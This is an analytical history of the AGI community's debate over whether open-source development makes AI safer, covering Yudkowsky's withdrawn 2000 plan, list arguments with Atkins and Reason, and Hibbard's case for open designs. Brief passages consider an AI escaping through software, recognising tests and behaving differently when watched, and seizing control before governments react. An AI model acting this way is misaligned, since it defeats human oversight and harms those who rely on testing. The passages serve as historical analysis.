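# The debate in the AGI community over open-source exchange as a safeguard

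## The AGI community, its mailing lists and the meanings of openness

People trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) have argued since the late 1990s over whether doing the research in public makes it safer. AGI means AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks people can, rather than one narrow task such as playing chess. The argument began among researchers, hobbyists and critics on a handful of email lists and has since spread to blogs, software projects and companies.

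Four claims are in dispute:

- Supporters of openness hold that outsiders who inspect the work will find errors its builders missed.
- They also hold that builders behave better when outsiders can see what they are doing and hold them to account.
- Opponents answer that published work reaches careless or hostile people, who can misuse it.
- They add that rivals can use it without paying any of its cost, which economists call free-riding.

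How much weight each claim deserves depends on what people share and who can see it. The mailing lists differed in both, and the same people often moved between them.

### Who could join and who could read

The Extropians list came first. It belonged to the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Bell founded in 1990 for transhumanists, people who hope to overcome human biological limits through technology. The Lifeboat Foundation dates the list to 1991. Greg Burch, a director of the institute, recalled in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* (1998) that at first only institute members and other paying subscribers could use it, and that most early posters knew one another off the list. The institute dropped the fee in about 1995, and strangers joined.

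By July 1996 posts were being archived, as More (1996) noted in *The Extropian Principles*. That October David McFadzean, who managed the list, reposted its welcome message in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe* (1996). The message warned new subscribers that the archive was public and that others might forward what they wrote. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a searchable copy of the archive, counts about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Members included the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. After technical trouble, the subscribers moved to a new list, extropy-chat, which also has a public archive.

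Anyone could read the list's archive, but the people most likely to object to the whole enterprise had the least encouragement to write in. The welcome message offered the list as a place to exchange new information and techniques, and "not as a forum for debating the basics". It also quoted a member, Hal Finney, who thought that people who found the group's aims immoral would gain little from joining.

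The next list was far more selective. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, a message to the Extropians dated 5 April, invited people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, the creation of intelligence greater than human, as fast as possible. Yudkowsky was nineteen. The list was to open on 11 April. (The charter in the same message has "Sunday, March 11th", and the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* repeats the March date, but it was 11 April that fell on a Sunday.)

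Yudkowsky approved each member himself. Applicants he did not know sent him a proposed first post or some other reason to admit them. He said that people with money would get in more easily than people with ideas, of whom he already had plenty. Members had to treat any post not marked "public" as semi-confidential. They could not publish it, quote from it or discuss its ideas with friends, and he would remove anyone who publicized it.

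Yudkowsky's main stated reason was to keep out bad posters, who he thought had worn down the Extropians list. His second was privacy, since members might want to "discuss bright ideas without giving them away entirely", or mention their income or where they lived. He recommended encryption for anything proprietary. The privacy concern was mostly a worry about free-riding. He did not list the danger of AI among his reasons. The charter welcomed any topic too sensitive for public discussion, which could have covered dangerous ideas, but he gave no example of one.

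He also sent questions of philosophy and ethics, including whether a given future was desirable at all, back to the Extropians, and kept business plans and projects on the private list. Members of the private list could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal, but they had little room to discuss whether a plan was right, and the Extropians might never have heard of it. Finding errors was still part of the private list's design. In its list of topics, Yudkowsky gave members a subject tag, RATN, for pointing out mistakes of logic or fact in one another's posts, and he encouraged third parties to say who was right.

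Even his plan for open-source AI reached the closed list first. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the list's members heard about the document that became *The Plan to Singularity* in September 1999. The Extropians got it on 1 January 2000.

SL4, which Yudkowsky started the next month, had a public archive. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale of how much future technology a person can contemplate without alarm. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who ran the AI company Webmind in those years, described it to Liron Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* as an extremist offshoot of the Extropians. He estimated that perhaps a tenth of the Extropians, including himself and Yudkowsky, thought it obvious that human intelligence was nowhere near the physical limit, and SL4 was for people who took that for granted. An early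 member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the list often discussed whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default. Moderators kept discussion at an advanced level. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), Yudkowsky called it a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list. The SL4 chat room, which ran on the same machine as the Extropy Institute's, was looser, and was described on its web page as sometimes friendly to newcomers.

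Goertzel started the AGI list in 2004, together with a sister list on the Singularity. Anyone could subscribe, and a public web archive holds the messages. His open-source AGI project, OpenCog, had separate lists for people working on the software. One of these, the OpenCog developers' list on the hosting site Launchpad, has an archive of 562 messages, in which members discuss student projects and how to get a robot to obey the command "Do Tai Chi".

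Meanwhile, general discussion was moving to the web. Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, with Yudkowsky among the contributors, and Yudkowsky launched the community site LessWrong in February 2009, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. Anyone could read LessWrong, and readers voted on what others wrote. Wei Dai, who had founded a philosophical list popular with the same people, told its subscribers in *everything-list and the Singularity* that most of Dai's online discussion now took place on LessWrong. By 2011 SL4 was nearly silent. LessWrong had a chat channel by April 2009 and another, on Slack, from 2015. Chat is less public than an archived list, because people who were absent can't read it later unless someone keeps a log.

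### The vocabulary of the lists

The community also gave AGI its name. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel told Luke Muehlhauser (2013) that he was editing a book with the working title "Real AI", feared the title would annoy people working on ordinary AI, and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in passing. When Goertzel and Bruce Klein held a first AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, Goertzel discovered that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even projects, that they kept quiet to protect their reputations, so for them openness began with admitting what they were working on.

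A *seed AI* is an AI built to improve its own design repeatedly. *Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that reliably acts for human benefit. In July 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first official mission combined both ideas: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

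*Takeoff* is the rise from human-level to far superhuman AI. It is called hard if it is very fast and soft if it is gradual. The futurist Ray Kurzweil forecast human-level AI for 2029 and the Singularity for 2045, sixteen years later. Goertzel told Shapira that he accepted 2029 but expected a much faster rise after that, because a human-level AGI could revise its own source code and build new hardware. The speed matters a great deal for openness, because sixteen years would give outsiders time to find a flaw in a running system and argue about the remedy, whereas if the rise takes months, they should find the flaw before anyone switches the system on.

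### What outsiders can check and what they can copy

"Sharing AGI research" can mean at least six things. Each gives outsiders something to examine, but they differ in how much they hand over.

| What the builders share | What an outsider can check | What an outsider can copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Whether the reasoning holds up and what it assumes | The general approach, with all the building still to do |
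| Designs | How the parts should fit together, and where the safety measures go | A plan that a capable team could carry out |
| Source code | What the program does, by reading and running it | The program, though not always what it has learned |
| Trained weights | How the trained system behaves on tests of the outsider's choosing | The trained system itself, which the outsider can also retrain for other purposes |
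| Test results | Whether the builders' claims are plausible; repeating the tests takes access to the system | Knowledge of which methods work |
| Decisions and funding | Who is in charge, who pays, and whether conduct matches promises | Nothing that runs |

On the early lists, *open source* meant software whose source code anyone may read, change and redistribute. Weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, mattered little to most projects on those lists, because their builders wrote much of the logic and knowledge by hand. Code and databases made up most of those systems. A modern language model has comparatively little code, and what it has learned is in its weights. A model has *open weights* if people can download those numbers, with or without the training data and code.

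*Transparency*, by contrast, means that outsiders can learn what a system is for, how it works and how its builders make decisions, possibly without getting a copy. A laboratory could publish its accounts, safety rules and board minutes without releasing anything a competitor could run. It could also post a model for download without explaining why it built the model or what data it used for training. The risk of misuse and free-riding depends mainly on what people can copy, but accountability depends more on what they can check. Error-finding is harder to classify, because the most thorough checks of a program require a copy of it.

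Projects were already choosing among these in the 2000s. *AGI*, a web catalogue of projects dating mainly from 2009, lists OpenCog with its code under an open-source licence, Nick Cassimatis's Polyscheme with research papers but no code, IBM's Watson as proprietary, and one project that its founder meant to keep half open and half closed. It also lists Boxer, a language-processing tool whose licence forbids commercial use. Such a licence is a sensible response to free-riding by law-abiding companies, but it would do little about misuse, since someone planning harm is unlikely to be deterred by its terms.

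### Many eyes

The best-known line in the case for finding errors in public, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", came from software. In an open-source project, volunteers read the code, report faults and propose changes, and maintainers decide which changes to accept and release new versions often. The programmer Eric Raymond described this method and coined the line in his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, first presented in 1997, using the operating system Linux as his main example. He meant that, with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will identify almost any problem quickly, and the fix will be obvious to somebody, though not necessarily the same person.

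The case for open-source exchange as a safeguard assumes several things. People have to want to inspect the code and be able to understand it. The Heartbleed flaw sat for about two years in OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library that much of the web relied on, before researchers reported it in 2014. Testers have to be able to run the program and reproduce the fault. Whoever finds it has to report it rather than exploit it, and users have to install the repaired version. The harm done in the meantime also has to be bearable, which it usually is when a program crashes but may not be when a seed AI rewrites itself badly.

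Raymond himself added that a project can hardly begin this way, because volunteers need something that runs before they can test it. In 2000 nobody on the lists had a working AGI, so the builders could offer mostly ideas and designs for public review, along with some early code.

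## Yudkowsky's plan for open-source AI and why he withdrew it

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky announced *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000) on the Extropians' public mailing list. He planned to develop AI as open source and so start an AI industry, with 2010 as the target date for the Singularity. By September he had marked large parts of the document obsolete, and SIAI, the institute proposed in it, was planning to have a private team build a seed AI. He defended the change on the same list, but gave different reasons in 2001 than in 2000.

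### An open core with an industry around it

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) said he thought nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials atom by atom, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, because of the weapons it would make possible. On existing trends, he gave it an even chance of arriving by 2010, but expected AI to take until about 2020. He thought a superhuman AI could prevent a war fought with such weapons, but only if it came first, so someone had to build it about ten years earlier than he expected.

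He did not think a single project could do that, because a mind was too complex for one team to write on a realistic budget. A team that tried would spend everything on basic tools. He proposed instead that volunteers develop the core architecture, called Aicore, as volunteers had developed Linux. Other programmers would then write modules for particular subjects. Someone who wanted software that could reason about cash flow would describe how cash flow behaves, and Aicore would supply the planning, prediction and learning. He compared Aicore to the protocols underneath the World Wide Web, and the modules to the web's content.

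The industry would begin with a modest tool that helped programmers find bugs and maintain their code. By Yudkowsky's figure, information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a moderate saving would give companies a reason to adopt Aicore and improve it. Later versions would share what they had learned through a worldwide pool and eventually optimize their own code. Finally, a project called Elisson would turn the accumulated software into a seed AI.

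Yudkowsky's plan used open source to make up for a shortage of labour. He argued that each brilliant new idea uses up more of a closed team's resources but attracts more programmers to an open project. His favourite example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that generated its own rules of thumb and did well at tasks from games to chip design. Yudkowsky wrote that a thousand programmers would be playing with Lenat's code if it were available.

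Yudkowsky argued for open source because it would speed up development, which he considered a safety measure because he expected the slow path to end in a nanotechnological war. He also wanted outsiders to test and debug the software, and he said that robustness was what open source did best, but by this he meant software reliable enough for a company to run. His case for open source did not include asking outsiders to check whether the seed AI would have safe goals.

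Yudkowsky briefly considered misuse. He was not worried that people would build bad versions of Aicore from what he posted on the web, because anyone bright enough to do so without his help was bright enough to think through the consequences. This reasoning assumes that good judgement comes with technical skill. It also stops applying once the code is public, since copying a program takes much less skill than writing one. Elsewhere he was more cautious, writing that AI in every computer could be nearly as bad as nanotechnology. He would not be specific, because listing everything that could go wrong did not necessarily help, "especially in public fora". From the second version of Aicore onward, he wanted precautions in the system's goals in case it began to improve itself unexpectedly.

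Yudkowsky did not plan to make the last step very open. Elisson might need a centralized effort, and when it looked ready, the institute would "quietly" rent the best available supercomputer and run it. He hoped to get that far without interference from politicians. Outsiders could have read the code for years, but they might not have known that the institute was about to run the final version.

### Money, patents and the engineers' way out

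Yudkowsky wanted around $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available so the work could last three years. That would support two developers, including himself. He thought that the institute could employ full teams and professional writers with about $10 million, and that with $100 million to $1 billion or more it should definitely reach the Singularity, perhaps before nanotechnology did. He expected the money to come from foundations and rich people in Silicon Valley. He also suggested "open-source grant proposals", which volunteers would write and the institute would submit.

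Yudkowsky ruled out venture capital because investors would probably insist on a proprietary design. He reckoned that the project would then gain ten full-time developers but lose a thousand volunteers. He did not expect Aicore to have a substantial user base within four years, and admitted that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic".

Yudkowsky's main worry about free-riding was that a company might build on Aicore, discover an algorithm that any mind needs, and patent it, which would block the project for twenty years. He proposed a licence he called "patentleft", under which anyone who built a module on Aicore would automatically give open-source projects the right to use any patent in it. Companies could still sell their modules and keep the code secret, but they could not stop Aicore's developers from reinventing what was inside. This was a much milder remedy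 for free-riding than withholding the work.

One part of the plan does use openness as a safeguard. Yudkowsky feared that when the seed AI was ready to run, the institute's board of directors, made up of funders who had never taken the Singularity seriously, would lose its nerve or start meddling with the design. If the code was open, the engineers could threaten to leave and take it with them. To make the threat credible, he wanted the institute to publish its accounts and salaries and to let departing staff take its contact lists. He added that open accounts are easier to trust.

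The protection shielded the engineers from their own board but did little to shield anyone else from the engineers. Yudkowsky thought the AI's goals were an engineering question, and that letting a board, a government or even a planetary vote decide them would probably make things worse. A reader who found the goals alarming could object on the mailing list or start a rival project, but the plan gave them no way to stop the original one.

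### Atkins asks by what right

According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky marked the plan obsolete on 1 September 2000, five weeks after the founding of SIAI. In a note at the top of the plan, he attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which he had set out in the second version of a design paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He thought building a seed AI might now take fewer resources, so there might be no need to start an industry first. Open source remained the fallback if the problem turned out harder than he expected.

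Yudkowsky's withdrawal of the plan follows from his original argument for it. He had wanted open source because it would supply labour, and if a small team could do the work, he no longer needed outside help. If he had wanted outsiders to catch mistakes in the AI's goals, a smaller team with less time would have been a reason to invite more outsiders.

Samantha Atkins, a list member who worked in software (and was not one of the Atkinses who co-founded SIAI), objected later that month in a thread that had begun with the "Earthweb", a proposal for people and software to solve problems together over a network. She preferred that approach to betting everything on one AI. She asked Yudkowsky "by what right" he would keep technology behind closed doors when it could be useful outside, including to other people trying to make the coming changes smoother. She also asked why he thought his group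 would see everything and did not need the eyeballs of other nerds. She found that assumption more arrogant than building the AI.

In his reply of 23 September, Yudkowsky said that he had first turned away from open source after thinking about how people could misuse the intermediate stages of a seed AI, then clarified that he meant less misuse than "miscellaneous economic fallout". He had already warned in the plan that AI well short of human level could raise productivity so fast that it caused mass unemployment, and he had wanted to speed up stabilizing uses, such as teaching software, ahead of the disruptive ones. He told Atkins that humanity would adjust if it had to live with the technology for fifty years, but that a seed AI could let it avoid the disruption altogether. He was also no longer sure that an AI industry would do much to help build one. Few people had shown that they understood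 *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and he had yet to see anyone extend it to areas he had not covered.

Yudkowsky's reasons for changing the plan did not settle what right he had to decide, and Atkins returned to that question six days later. She asked whether he thought he was qualified to choose, for everyone, which technology should be available. She also asked whether the people working with him would get a say, or whether letting him decide was a condition of joining. She argued that publishing the work would allow oversight and outside input, and might lead to other applications that the project would turn out to need. She also argued that the economic fallout was coming anyway, because companies were already using AI in ways that would cause it, and that pieces of SIAI's project would add little.

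That last point is about what was later called *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds to what people could already do without it. It's a good argument if SIAI's work was roughly as advanced as everyone else's. If Yudkowsky was as far ahead as he believed, the pieces could have added a lot of risk, but Atkins doubted much of his theory and had no reason to accept that he was that far ahead. Neither could show how advanced the work would be, since nobody had built any of it.

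Yudkowsky's complaint about readers is a serious objection to the many-eyes argument, which depends on people who can follow the work. But he measured understanding by whether someone could extend the design, and a reader who thought the design was wrong would have little reason to try. Atkins told him that understanding a proposal is quite different from agreeing with it. She also thought the design was a smaller problem than getting people to agree with everything he had built around it.

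### Tymes and the unwritten notes

The following April, SIAI got some publicity, and the Extropians discussed it in a thread called "Making HAL Your Pal". One member, Eugene Leitl, would not believe in the project until he saw running code. Adrian Tymes agreed and complained that when he had offered to help implement the programming language in Yudkowsky's plan, Yudkowsky had asked him to wait until the notes were in order.

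Tymes thought the notes should be posted at once, even if incomplete. As another member quoted him, Tymes argued from his own experience of building complex systems that publishing enough detail for somebody else to do the work was, in practice, necessary to finish it. Others could then see what was missing and fill it in. Someone who keeps a design in his head can also fool himself that it is organized. Tymes thought that how SIAI handled the sudden interest had a small chance, single-digit per cent at best, of making the difference between a Friendly AI before 2010 and an unfriendly one around 2030 or later.

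His example was a calculator for plasma engines that he had posted to the list. He noticed an error in it only after posting it, and as far as he knew, nobody else had found it. The example supports his claim that publishing makes an author check his own work, but it counts slightly against the many-eyes argument, because other readers apparently missed the error.

Yudkowsky answered that he was SIAI's only full-time person and was busy writing about Friendly AI. He said that if he tried to get everything to everyone, nothing would get finished. He had recently dropped everything for about a week to write Goertzel a paper on making Webmind's system Friendly, and then Webmind collapsed. Tymes replied that Yudkowsky would remain the only full-time person until he let others help. He said Yudkowsky could keep his working notes and code in a public place and point people there, without writing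 polished papers.

In this case, the obstacle to openness was time. Publishing takes the author time before it brings in any help, whereas *The Plan to Singularity* had treated it mostly as a way to save labour. Another member, Mitchell Porter, suggested that anyone impatient pick a module that any seed AI would need and write it themselves, using *Coding a Transhuman AI* as the blueprint. Brian Atkins of SIAI quoted this advice and asked readers to comment on the institute's new book-length text on Friendly AI, half-seriously offering a free lunch for any comment that SIAI used.

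That text shows that SIAI was closing the AI's code but leaving its ideas and much of its safety theory open to criticism. Yudkowsky had circulated the text as an "open commentary" version before the official launch, with an index of questions he had already heard. MIRI did not make nondisclosure its default until 2018. Outsiders could check the reasoning but would have no way to tell whether the eventual program followed it.

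### Three engineering reasons

In July 2001 a member who posted under the name Reason asked why SIAI had no project on SourceForge, a website that hosts open-source software, when so many programmers there were interested in AI. Yudkowsky said the institute might open-source its tools, but that the AI itself was the wrong kind of project, for three reasons:

1. Open source works best when people already understand what they are building. Linux, for instance, was not the first version of Unix.
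2. It is very hard to start without running code that does something impressive, and an AGI might need an enormous amount of code before it could do anything.
3. It suits a loose, scattered team, whereas an AI, especially early on, would probably need a very tightly knit one.

Economic fallout was no longer on the list. Yudkowsky now said that he had once planned on open source but had learned better from reading Eric Raymond. But *The Plan to Singularity* had already quoted Raymond's essays and recommended them to its readers. It had also accepted the second point outright, saying that the institute would build something that ran before it looked for volunteers. Yudkowsky had instead changed his view of how a mind divides into parts. In 2000 he wrote that the whole open-source strategy depended on splitting the AI into a shared core and separate modules. By July 2001 he expected everyone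 on the team to need a deep understanding of the whole system.

Reason addressed each of the three points. He argued that a project is understood well enough once someone has mostly completed its top-level design, and that software without such a design is doomed whether it is open or closed. He also argued that a partly finished tool or a framework is enough to attract developers. He thought a close team should do the first design, but in every project he had encountered, at least 80% of the programming time went to fleshing out things that somebody had already specified. He proposed that SIAI turn its theory into a framework with defined slots for components, publish it, announce it widely, and see who would build the components.

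This was close to the original Aicore. Yudkowsky replied that a living mind would be more complicated than that. He said that if some part could be cleanly separated, SIAI could give it to a part-time volunteer inside a closed-source project, and he thought open source became possible only well below the level of cognitive science. His third objection would not apply to a cleanly separated part, but he would still have kept at least some such parts closed, and he gave no engineering reason for doing so.

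The reasons he offered over the year differ in what they concern and in what would make them lapse.

| Reason for closing the project | What it concerns | When it would stop applying |
|---|---|---|
| A small team may be enough | Labour | If seed AI proves harder than he expected |
| Intermediate versions could disrupt the economy | Safety | If society has time to adapt |
| An AI industry may not help | Labour | If commercial modules turn out to be useful in a seed AI |
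| Few readers understand the design | Labour, and the quality of outside review | When more people learn it, which publishing would help |
| Nobody has built anything like it | Engineering | After the first working system |
| There is no running code | Engineering | After the first good demonstration |
| The work needs a close team | Engineering | When the design is stable enough to divide |

Of these reasons, only the economic worry is about harm. The engineering reasons are sensible, and Reason's reply weakens them but doesn't refute them, since he admitted he knew comparatively little about the subject and had seen no model implementation. But they all get weaker as the project succeeds. An AGI close to completion would have running code and a design that somebody understood. Open source should work well at that stage, but that is also when releasing the code would be most dangerous.

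A case for keeping a nearly finished AGI closed therefore needs a different argument. The obvious one is that anyone with the code could run the AGI, perhaps after changing its goals, so the least careful person with a copy would decide when it was safe enough. Yudkowsky did not use that argument with either Atkins or Reason. He also did not account for the mistakes that outside readers of the code might have caught.

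### What became of Flare

SIAI did run one open project, Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky wanted for AI work. Flare stored programs and their data in XML, a text format that labels each piece of information, so that software could easily attach notes to programs, including its own code. In his plan, Yudkowsky had treated Flare as the easy, conventional part, which he could hand to another programmer. He had guessed that a first version could be open to the public within six months to a year of the handover.

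On 16 July 2001, four days after the exchange with Reason, Yudkowsky posted preliminary material on Flare in *PROJ: Flare* (2001) and asked for volunteers and a possible leader. The project had no funding. A week later, in *Fwd: flare announcement* (2001), he forwarded the news that SIAI's board had chosen Dmitriy Myshkin to run it. According to the Singularity Institute's *proj overview* (2001), Flare had a fully open-source licence adapted from Python's, and Myshkin answered only to the board, so Yudkowsky had no authority over him. The Flare Project's website listed a team of five, with Yudkowsky responsible for specifications and architecture.

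The team was still working on the design at that point and hoped to write the first line of code in late August. Brian Atkins had said in April that SIAI had no plans to rely on Flare, and according to the project overview, the AI programmers were expected to start in Python. SIAI officially cancelled Flare in 2003.

Flare was a poor test of whether Yudkowsky was right about open source. It began with no money and without the running code that both Raymond and Yudkowsky had said a new project needs. Its fate is some evidence that a cause alone won't attract enough programmers to an unfinished tool. Because the project never had an AGI for outsiders to inspect, it provides almost no evidence about whether they would find dangerous errors in one.

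### His position after 2001

In later messages, Yudkowsky also doubted that openness would protect against an AI. In February 2002 Robert Bradbury urged the Extropians to choose open-source software even where it did less, because he knew of no greater risk to humanity than an amoral AI that escaped and spread through closed-source programs. Yudkowsky told him not to bother, at least for that reason. He thought open-source security was excellent against other humans, but was not sure it would make much difference to an AI. An AI far better than people at finding flaws may still find plenty to exploit in a program that many people have checked. This argument concerns the software an AI might attack, and leaves open whether reviewers could find mistakes in the AI's own design before anyone runs it, when they would not yet be competing with it.

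Yudkowsky was blunter about public oversight. In May 2003, during the SL4 argument over Bill Hibbard's *SIAI critique*, he wrote that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. He said democracy had "known bugs" that would kill people in a Singularity. His view on this had not changed since 2000, when he wanted neither a board nor a planetary vote to set the AI's goals. But under his 2000 plan, anyone could have taken the code and left. A closed project loses that check unless it lets departing staff take the code with them.

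By 2004 SIAI had a stricter rule about when to start. Emerson (2004) stated in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin, that SIAI would not begin a project with major potential for existential risk until someone had proved that the result would be good for all humanity. It was recruiting a hand-picked core team, with two confirmed members so far, including Yudkowsky. The institute had received about $9,000 in March and April, most of it from one donor, and was seeking donors to match $10,000 in gifts towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky.

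A required proof is a stronger safeguard than anything in *The Plan to Singularity*, which allowed the seed AI to be run as soon as it looked capable enough. It also depends heavily on whoever checks the proof, and the bulletin named no reviewer from outside the institute.

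## Hibbard and Goertzel's case for open AGI designs

Samantha Atkins had asked Yudkowsky by what right he would decide for everyone. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who wrote scientific visualization software, developed a similar complaint into a full argument. In 2003 he wanted a government agency to regulate AI, and by 2008 he wanted the designs to be open source as well. Ben Goertzel defended open development in 2012 for partly different reasons.

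### The list debate of May 2003

SIAI had written that AI needed no government regulation, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to get Friendly AI right. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, objected that the AIs' values would be chosen by whoever owned the computers, not by the researchers. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by corporations and governments. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. A researcher with a breakthrough might publish it, sell it or lose it to a government, but a wealthy organization would end up with it in every case. Hibbard thought that only a broad public movement, working through an agency that monitored AI development, could make the owners protect everyone else.

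Hibbard posted this to SL4 and the AGI list on 9 May. Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that "the problem is people doing it by accident". He saw no reason to fight over an AI's values, because anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could equally well give it values that represented the whole species, while anyone who didn't would get an AI that did something else entirely. He worried that a company trying to build an AI for profit would lack the understanding to avoid a catastrophe, and that very large computers might let people produce an AI by brute force without understanding it.

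He also rejected six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics. Hibbard denied holding several of them, such as the idea that AI morality is an easy problem, but they disagreed about two that matter for openness.

One question was whether a builder can keep the theory secret. Hibbard argued on 11 May that important algorithms had always leaked before long, and that the essential algorithms for intelligence would not stay secret from powerful organizations. If he was right, secrecy mainly keeps a design from the public and from people without much money.

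The other question was whether an official can tell from a design whether it is safe. Yudkowsky doubted it, and said that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher understood enough to have written them unaided. Hibbard replied that nuclear power regulators do something similar. Yudkowsky's doubt applies to open source as much as to regulation, because volunteers who lack that understanding would be no better than officials at judging the design.

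Goertzel joined in on 23 May. Hibbard quoted him in a reply on 26 May as saying that the "most key point" was the division between people who considered a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who expected a soft one. Regulation and careful peer review might help in a soft takeoff, but there would be no time for them in a hard one. Goertzel himself expected something "semi-hard", which he did not find very reassuring. Hibbard thought real machine intelligence was decades off and the Singularity years or decades further, because a mind needs a long time to learn good judgement. He added that whistle-blowers would probably soon expose a hidden project in an open society, and that he found it hard to imagine anyone creating a safe Singularity in secret.

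Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. Hibbard said that his case rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation. He did draft a regulation at SIAI's request, though he had already admitted that regulation guaranteed nothing.

Goertzel's remark explains much of the quarrel, but people who agreed on the speed of takeoff could still disagree about what to fear. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) hardly discusses speed. Hibbard said he was less worried about an AI that failed to learn human values than about one that accurately learned its rich owners' values and dominated everyone else for them. Luke Muehlhauser, by then SIAI's executive director, was just as worried about well-meaning builders who underestimated unintended consequences. If the owners are the danger, outsiders need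 to see what they are building, but the number of people who can switch the AI on matters more if the danger is accidents.

### Builders as agents of humanity

Hibbard, in *Open Source AI*, a short paper for the first AGI conference in 2008, argued for open designs from the way societies supervise people who act on behalf of others:

1. Modern societies depend on specialists, and many specialists make decisions for other people, as officials do for voters and executives do for shareholders.
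2. Anyone who acts as an agent for others may serve his own interests at their expense.
3. An essential protection is transparency, which means that the people represented can learn what the agent decides and in what circumstances.
4. Superhuman AI will affect humanity more than any earlier technology, so its designers and the people who control their resources represent everyone, "whether they like it or not". The stakes will make the temptation to cheat intense.
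5. Law and public opinion should therefore recognize them as humanity's agents, and preventing corruption will then require transparency, including an open-source design.

Most of this is hard to object to, but Hibbard gave too little support for the final clause. He defines transparency in terms of what agents decide, and people can often learn that without a copy of the design. For example, shareholders rarely need a product's blueprints to supervise executives.

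The argument needs a further premise, that the cheating would happen in the design. That's plausible for AI. If a company built an AI to put its owners first, the evidence would be in the AI's goals, and the company's accounts might look normal. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, written in support of a petition he was promoting that year, gave the example of Volkswagen, which could misdescribe its emissions software because the code was a trade secret. But researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess emissions without the source code, by testing cars on the road. The software recognized laboratory tests and lowered emissions during them. If an AI could also recognize tests conducted in ordinary use, reading its code would matter more.

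Transparency also works only if somebody has the power to act on what it reveals. Voters can remove an official, but people who read an open design, as under Yudkowsky's 2000 plan, have no such power over its builders. Hibbard recognized this, since his fifth step starts with the law. He proposed open source in addition to the regulator he had asked for in 2003, and without some such authority the argument about agents is much weaker.

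### Many minds and the limits of proof

The second argument in *Open Source AI* is about mistakes. Yudkowsky wanted an AI design that would let its builders prove the AI would stay friendly as it rewrote itself. Shane Legg had argued on his blog in 2006 that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky had replied that he only wanted to prove that its intentions would last. Hibbard sided with Legg because an AI has to store its intentions in physical hardware, so proving that they will last also requires proving something about the physical world.

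However, a mathematician can prove that a program will keep its goals if the hardware works as specified, and such a proof could be valuable even though the hardware might fail. Hibbard's case for openness doesn't depend on whether a proof is possible. If it isn't, he thought, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to examine the design for flaws. If it is, openness still helps, because proposed proofs often contain errors and open publication is the best way to find them. A large community can also check that the design meets the conditions the proof assumes.

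The last of these is the strongest, and it applies to SIAI's 2004 rule, which required a proof of safety before any dangerous project could begin but named no outside reviewer. Publishing the proof alone would let mathematicians check the reasoning, but they would still need the design to check whether the proof was about the program SIAI intended to run. Proof-checking software can now confirm every step of a formal proof, so fewer people need to read the steps, but a person still has to judge whether the theorem establishes the right property of the right program.

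Hibbard assumed that additional readers would be useful. He did not answer the complaint Yudkowsky had been making since 2000 that hardly anyone understood the designs he had already published.

### Public trust and the example of Vis5D

Hibbard expected a fierce political fight over AI. He thought open designs would set a tone of cooperation and reassure people that they, and experts they trusted, were part of the decision. He was puzzled that SIAI insisted AI must satisfy strict constraints while its leader had expressed contempt for politics, because he could not see who would enforce the constraints if governments did not. He asked whether SIAI meant to build an AI that would take control of the world before governments could react. He acknowledged that SIAI's leadership was changing. Goertzel had become its director of research in early 2007, and SIAI was now sponsoring his OpenCog project.

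Hibbard offered his own experience as evidence. In 1989 he had released Vis5D, which he described as the first open-source system for three-dimensional visualization, followed by VisAD and Cave5D. None of his earlier fears came true, and other people's generosity constantly surprised him. The mailing lists had "occasional foolishness but never any flame wars", whereas the community around a proprietary system in his own department was full of mistrust and technical problems.

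Hibbard called this evidence anecdotal, and it is, since he was one programmer comparing his own projects with a single rival system. It slightly supports the claim about cooperation. It provides almost no evidence about misuse, because a hostile user could do very little with a program that draws pictures of data. It is also barely relevant to the many-eyes argument, because Hibbard reported how people treated one another, not how many errors they found.

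### Bad actors, takeoff and the comparison with weapons

Hibbard accepted that open-source AI might help "malicious and incompetent people" build harmful AIs. He argued that benign and competent people should build AIs first and use them to stop the harmful ones. He expected AI to appear first in a liberal democracy, where an informed public could keep the government's intentions good.

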